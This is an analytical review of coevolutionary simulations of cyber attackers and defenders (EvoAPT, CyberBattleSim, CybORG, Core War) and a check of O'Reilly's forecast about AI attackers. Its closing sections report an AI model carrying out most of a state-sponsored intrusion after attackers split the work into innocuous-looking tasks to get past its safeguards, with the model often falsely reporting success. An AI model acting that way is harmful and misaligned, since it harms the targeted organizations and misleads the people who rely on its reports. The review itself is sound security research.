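DARK-HORSE covers one stage of an advanced persistent threat, a long, stealthy campaign by an organized group. EvoAPT models the wider contest between such groups and the people who patch and monitor software. Shlapentokh-Rothman, Kelly and colleagues built EvoAPT on BRON, a system that links public catalogs of attack patterns, software weaknesses and known vulnerabilities (*Coevolutionary Modeling of Cyber Attack Patterns and Mitigations Using Public Datasets*, 2021).

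BRON lets users trace an attack pattern to the software it has affected. For example, the catalog entry "Using Malicious Files" leads to a weakness in access permissions, then to a vulnerability recorded in 2011, and then to old versions of Google Chrome. Experts have scored the severity of each vulnerability from 0 to 10. *Using a Collated Cybersecurity Dataset for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents EvoAPT as one example of how BRON can support modeling and simulation.

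An attack in EvoAPT consists of three patterns from a catalog of 579, plus one vulnerability. A defense consists of four mitigations, at most three of which can be monitoring. Monitoring reduces the severity score of the chosen software to zero. The other mitigations update an operating system or application to the next version, which may not be safer. EvoAPT then looks up which software on the network the attack still affects and adds up the severity scores. A higher total is better for the attack and worse for the defense.

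The researchers tested two networks, with 147 and 787 nodes, and three kinds of arms race:

- In the standard variant, attacks and defenses take turns evolving.
- In the lockstep variant, attacks evolve for several generations while the defenses stay fixed, and the defenses then get fewer generations to respond. This represents the delay before anyone notices a stealthy attack.
- In the most-recent-attack variant, each side evolves only against the best opponent from the previous generation. This represents a security community that rushes to counter the latest publicized attack.

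The table shows what dominated on the larger network. The number after each pattern is how many times it appeared in the best attacks across 30 runs. The last row gives the totals from testing the best defenses against a small set of attacks from other runs, and lower totals are better.

| | Standard | Lockstep | Most recent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading attack patterns | XML Oversized Payloads (15), Overflow Buffers (12), Restful Privilege Escalation (12) | DOM-Based XSS (17), Overflow Buffers (15), XML Nested Payloads (14) | Overflow Buffers (20), DOM-Based XSS (14), XML Oversized Payloads (12), XSS Using MIME Type Mismatch (12) |
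| Operating system updates | 53% | 58% | 54% |
| Monitoring | 27.5% | 25% | 23% |
| Application updates | 19.5% | 17% | 23% |
| Mitigations on servers | 45% | 44% | 67% |
| Application mitigated most | Adobe Acrobat | Adobe Acrobat | Internet Explorer |
| Average harm from unfamiliar attacks | 408,623 | 408,591 | 408,746 |

Overflow attacks write more data than a program has reserved memory for, the XML patterns overload software with large or deeply nested documents, and XSS runs an attacker's script in a web page. Defenses mitigated Windows 10 more than any other operating system under all three variants.

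The clearest difference is that defenses in the most-recent-attack variant favored servers, which Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues couldn't explain. The ranking of attack patterns is less stable. Under lockstep, for instance, DOM-Based XSS ranked first on the larger network but wasn't in the top five on the smaller one, where Overflow Buffers came first.

Overflow Buffers and a few other patterns did well because the catalogs link them to very many vulnerabilities. The researchers found such patterns in all the strongest attacks, whichever variant they used. The patterns' success therefore reflects how the catalogs are organized at least as much as any adaptation to the defenses.

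The variants' defenses held up almost equally well against unfamiliar attacks. Lockstep did best, followed by the standard variant, the most-recent-attack variant and defenses evolved against a single fixed attack, which averaged 408,782 points. Lockstep beat the most-recent-attack variant by only 155 points and the fixed-attack defenses by 191, or less than 0.05 percent. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues nevertheless describe the penalty for focusing on one opponent as "high".

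The gaps are small partly because four mitigations can't do much to protect a network of 787 nodes. The maximum possible harm on this network was 426,814, and the best attacks averaged within 0.04 percent of it under every variant. Because these results are all so close to the maximum, the simulation provides little evidence about which kind of arms race produces stronger attackers.

Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues also credit coevolution with exploring a wide range of attacks. The standard variant found about 93 percent of the patterns that could harm the networks, lockstep found 94 percent and the most-recent-attack variant found 91 percent. But 30 final populations of 20 attacks contain 1,800 patterns in total. Choosing that many at random from the catalog would find about 96 percent of it on average, so the coverage isn't evidence of a good search.

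EvoAPT's main simplification is that it scores an attack from past reports and general severity ratings, without simulating the attack's effects. The score leaves out what the attacker wanted to steal and how one step of a campaign prepares for the next.

### From real scans to database lookups

Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues compare how realistic these systems are by whether they run actual attack code. DARK-HORSE is the most realistic because it runs a real scanning tool. DIFFRACTED comes next, with code that imitates a denial-of-service attack. The researchers don't rank AVAIL, but it fits below DIFFRACTED because it represents malware only by how fast it spreads. EvoAPT is the most abstract because it runs no attack and looks up the scores in a database. But it is the only one of the four whose attacks come from a catalog of real attack patterns, linked to vulnerabilities in real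 software.

Running real code also limits how much a model can search. One contest in DARK-HORSE took about a minute, and Kelly and colleagues ran each experiment only twice. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues ran EvoAPT 30 times for every variant on both networks.

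## Whether the models anticipate how adversaries adapt

ALFA's researchers have made weaker and stronger claims about how their models can help defenders. The weakest is that the models can reveal possible attacks nobody had listed. In 2020, O'Reilly and colleagues wrote that simulating what could happen helps by "identifying unforeseen or particularly critical attacks". The attacks only have to be possible for finding them to be useful.

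They also say that RIVALS should let defenders "anticipate attacks and design for resilience and resistance." This is a harder goal, because the defenses the models favor must also hold up against attacks from outside the simulation.

The strongest claim about the models is that they predict what real adversaries will do next. In January 2025, O'Reilly told MIT News that simulated arms races help to "anticipate what countermeasures may be used when we take measures to defend ourselves". MIT Sloan's *What is artificial adversarial intelligence?* repeats this, but says "likely countermeasures" where O'Reilly said "may". In July, she told Woods that if companies pooled information about their breaches, researchers could find "ways to predict what [adversaries will] do next".

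The coevolutionary models don't learn from breach reports. In 2020, O'Reilly and colleagues described their approach as "not data driven" and considered this its niche. They also listed open questions, including whether ransomware's next mutation can be predicted.

### Learning agents in CyberBattleSim

The four network studies mostly evolved plans that the attacker or defender fixed in advance. Later experiments trained agents, which observe the network and choose an action at each step. *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues, 2023) compared several training methods in CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator.

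The network had six machines. The attacker had 1,542 possible actions and earned points for successful exploits. The defender could restore a machine to its original state, which cancelled the points the attacker had earned there but took the machine offline for 15 steps. A neural network chose each side's actions.

One training method, A2C, is a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network toward the actions that earned more reward. Three others, called FB-ES, CEM and (1+1)-ES, are evolution strategies, which vary a network's settings at random and move toward the versions that score better. The researchers also alternated A2C with an evolution strategy. Each method trained an attacker and a defender together for 24 hours, and every attacker then played 100 games against every defender:

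| Training method | Average reward of its attacker | Average reward its defender allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 349 | 296 |
| A2C and FB-ES | 345 | 189 |
| A2C and CEM | 340 | 233 |
| FB-ES | 323 | 205 |
| CEM | 293 | 216 |
| (1+1)-ES | 98 | 300 |
| None (random actions) | 38 | 279 |
| No defender | – | 325 |

The best defender, trained with A2C and FB-ES together, reduced the attackers' average reward by 42 percent compared with no defender. The defenders trained with A2C alone and with (1+1)-ES also faced a learning attacker in training, but they did worse than one that acted at random, so training against an adapting opponent isn't enough to produce a good defense.

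The same study included a simpler game with three devices, where the methods produced attackers that favored different opening moves. Which attacker did best also depended on the defender. Shashkov and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods or chance caused these differences, because they trained only one network per method. Either way, the simulation would give a defender several predictions of an attacker's next move.

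### Teams of agents in CybORG

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), Hemberg, Liu and colleagues used a larger simulator called CybORG. In the scenario, a blue team of five agents defends the networks of a fictional nation against a red team of six. Whenever a simulated user can't complete a task, blue loses points and red gains them, even if blue's own countermeasures caused the failure. Blue's best possible score is therefore zero. The original scenario, a public challenge, trains only blue teams, so the researchers extended it to let red learn too.

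The researchers tried representing an agent's behavior as a table with the probability of each action in each state, and as a short piece of Python code that grammatical evolution assembles from if-statements. For example, a blue agent's code might include a rule to analyze a machine if it has more than one connection.

Each population had ten candidates, and each run lasted at least 20 generations. The researchers ran six trials of each setup. They ran each contest twice, for 75 steps each time. In the coevolutionary runs, every red candidate faced every blue one, and each candidate's fitness was its average result. In the one-sided runs, only red or only blue evolved, against an opponent with fixed rules.

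Coevolved teams had fluctuating scores and scored lower than teams trained against a fixed opponent, which reached higher peaks and held them for longer. The code-based agents reached training scores about ten times as high as the table-based ones. The charts don't show the variation between the six trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

Some runs used a language model for mutation. Instead of changing an integer in the list behind an agent, the algorithm sent the agent's code to the model and asked for an altered version. This took several attempts to get right:

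- With only the code in the prompt, the model usually inserted functions that didn't exist.
- Adding the grammar improved the syntax, but the model made only minor changes.
- Instructions to expand the code led to larger changes that made little sense.
- The changes became sensible once the prompt told the model to consider itself a cybersecurity expert.

GPT-3.5 returned valid code in 92 percent of 4,552 mutations, and Phi-4 did so in 99 percent of 266. But red teams trained against a fixed opponent scored lower with the GPT-3.5 mutations than with ordinary ones. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could contribute.

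### Why a lower score may not mean a worse defense

The scoring rule alone can explain why both coevolved teams scored lower. Suppose red earns 100 points against a weak fixed defender, and blue loses none against a weak fixed attacker. If two coevolved teams then meet and red earns 40 points, red scores 40 instead of 100 and blue scores −40 instead of 0. Both scores are lower than in one-sided training, even though both teams may have become more skilled.

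The fixed attacker in the CybORG study seems to have been weak. Blue populations that trained against it included an agent with a perfect score before any evolution had taken place. A high score against this attacker is therefore poor evidence of a strong defense.

To find out which training produces better defenses, the researchers would have to stop the evolution and test both kinds of team against attackers that neither had faced. The coevolved defense might do better because it had faced more varied attacks, or worse because it had adapted to the particular behavior of its own opponents. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such out-of-sample test and plan to do so in future work. EvoAPT included one, which showed almost no difference.

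MOVE, a simulator from outside ALFA, shows how easily these scores can mislead. In *What Is Your MOVE* (2020), Knezevic, Picek and colleagues evolved attackers and defenders on networks of up to 1,000 nodes. On the largest networks, attackers averaged 6.1 successful exploits against a fixed defender and 53.5 when the defenders evolved too. The second figure is a sum over many opponents, though Knezevic and colleagues describe the change as an increase. If each attacker met all 30 defenders in the population, the attackers' score drops from 6.1 to about 1.8 exploits per defender, and the defenders' score drops from 3.9 to 2.7. Both sides would then score lower when both evolve, as in CybORG.

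Knezevic and colleagues also conclude that evolved strategies perform far better than random ones. This is a weak test, because real attackers and defenders don't act at random.

### Evolved programs against unseen opponents

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that the CybORG study lacks, though in a game called Core War. Its programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate new programs. People have written Core War programs since 1984, so the researchers also had hundreds of opponents that their own algorithm hadn't produced.

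The researchers first evolved one program against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96.3 percent of the human programs, but individually they could beat or tie only 27.9 percent on average. Most had learned to beat the opponent they trained on but did poorly against the others.

The researchers then evolved programs over several rounds, with each new program competing against the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the winners beat or tied a rising average share of unseen human programs from round to round. One of the strongest programs beat or tied 84.5 percent of them. Training against the full history of winners produced 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than training against only the latest one.

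This result supports the idea behind ALFA's models more directly than ALFA's own experiments do, because the programs succeeded against opponents from outside the simulated arms race. But part of the gain may have come from extra search, since each round started from all the earlier winners. The method also evolves a single line of programs with the same goal and possible moves, whereas RIVALS evolves attackers and defenders whose goals and possible moves differ.

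The experiment also tested robustness rather than prediction. Kumar and colleagues showed that evolved programs could beat human-written ones, but they didn't test whether evolution could predict what a human programmer would write next.

### Objections and ALFA's replies

The grammar limits what can evolve, so the models can find new combinations of known moves but not new kinds of move. For example, the unforeseen attack patterns reported for AVAIL could differ from familiar ones only in the number, strength and duration of the attacks.

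O'Reilly and colleagues consider the grammar an advantage because security experts can check its assumptions. But checking them doesn't help with attacks that the experts also failed to imagine.

The newer agents are similarly limited by their simulator. The neural networks in CyberBattleSim don't need a grammar, but they can only choose from the simulator's list of actions. A language model can write code that a grammar would rule out, but the code won't work if it needs something the simulator doesn't contain.

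The simulators also leave out much of what happens in real networks. Defenders in CyberBattleSim can restore a compromised machine but can't patch it, as real defenders often would. Shashkov and colleagues add that their agents would be ineffective on a network with a different layout from the one they trained on.

O'Reilly and colleagues reply that simulation is appropriate when a physical testbed is too slow or includes irrelevant detail. They recommend working with security researchers to find the right level of abstraction. CybORG also has an emulator built from virtual machines, where researchers can test trained agents under more realistic conditions. Hemberg and colleagues plan to study whether their code-based agents transfer to emulation and to other scenarios.

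These limits would matter less if the models had a record of correct forecasts. But neither O'Reilly and colleagues nor the CyberBattleSim and CybORG studies report a case in which anyone recorded a model's prediction and later compared it with real attacks. The 2020 paper calls it "imperative" to develop measures of success.

Researchers could run such a check with EvoAPT by restricting its catalogs to entries from before a certain date, evolving attacks, and seeing whether real attackers later used the patterns the model favored. They would also have to compare the model with a simple rule, such as choosing the patterns linked to the most vulnerabilities. Those patterns dominated EvoAPT's results, so the model might add little to the rule.

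Forecasts may also go out of date faster as both sides automate. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder, Huang and colleagues studied attacks on automated detection systems using the threat model of Locked Shields, a large European cyber defense exercise. They report evidence that more automation on both sides speeds up the cycle of attack and response.

### O'Reilly's forecast about AI attackers

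In the July 2025 interview with Woods, O'Reilly also made a personal forecast that attackers were "highly unlikely" to deploy autonomous agents that consult a language model while running in networks or devices, because defenders would detect software making calls to a model. She expected attackers to use generative AI beforehand, to prepare attacks faster, more accurately and in greater volume.

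O'Reilly's expectation about preparation was right. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes state-backed groups that used Google's Gemini model to research targets, write phishing messages and develop tools. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the same uses in the last months of 2025.

Her doubts about agents that consult a model have held up less well. In June 2025, the month before the interview appeared, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware that queried a language model while it ran. A group backed by the Russian government was using it against Ukraine. Google disclosed it in November as the first such malware it had seen in live operations. The malware was far from an autonomous agent, since it sent the model prewritten requests and ran the commands that came back. Another program that Google saw in real operations used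 AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, where calls to a model might not look suspicious.

A more autonomous case followed in late 2025, when Anthropic reported a campaign against about 30 organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, says that Anthropic's Claude model carried out most of the intrusion while people set the objectives. People also had to check the results, because the model's reports of success were often false. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work. Attackers can also run a system like this on their own machines, and victims then can't detect it by looking for calls to a model.

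Both cases weaken O'Reilly's argument that detection would deter attackers, though neither exactly matches what she considered unlikely. The malware in Ukraine queried a model from the victim's machine but had little autonomy. Claude had much more autonomy, but Irregular doesn't say that the software directing it ran inside the victims' networks. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported more experimental malware that queried a model. The group had also found a tool advertised as having autonomous agents, but no evidence of anyone using those agents in real attacks.

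O'Reilly based this forecast on how easily defenders could detect calls to a model, and cited no simulation for it. The CybORG study couldn't have tested the forecast, because its language model only rewrote the agents' code between contests, and the agents then ran without the language model. The forecast's mixed record is therefore not evidence for or against the coevolutionary models.
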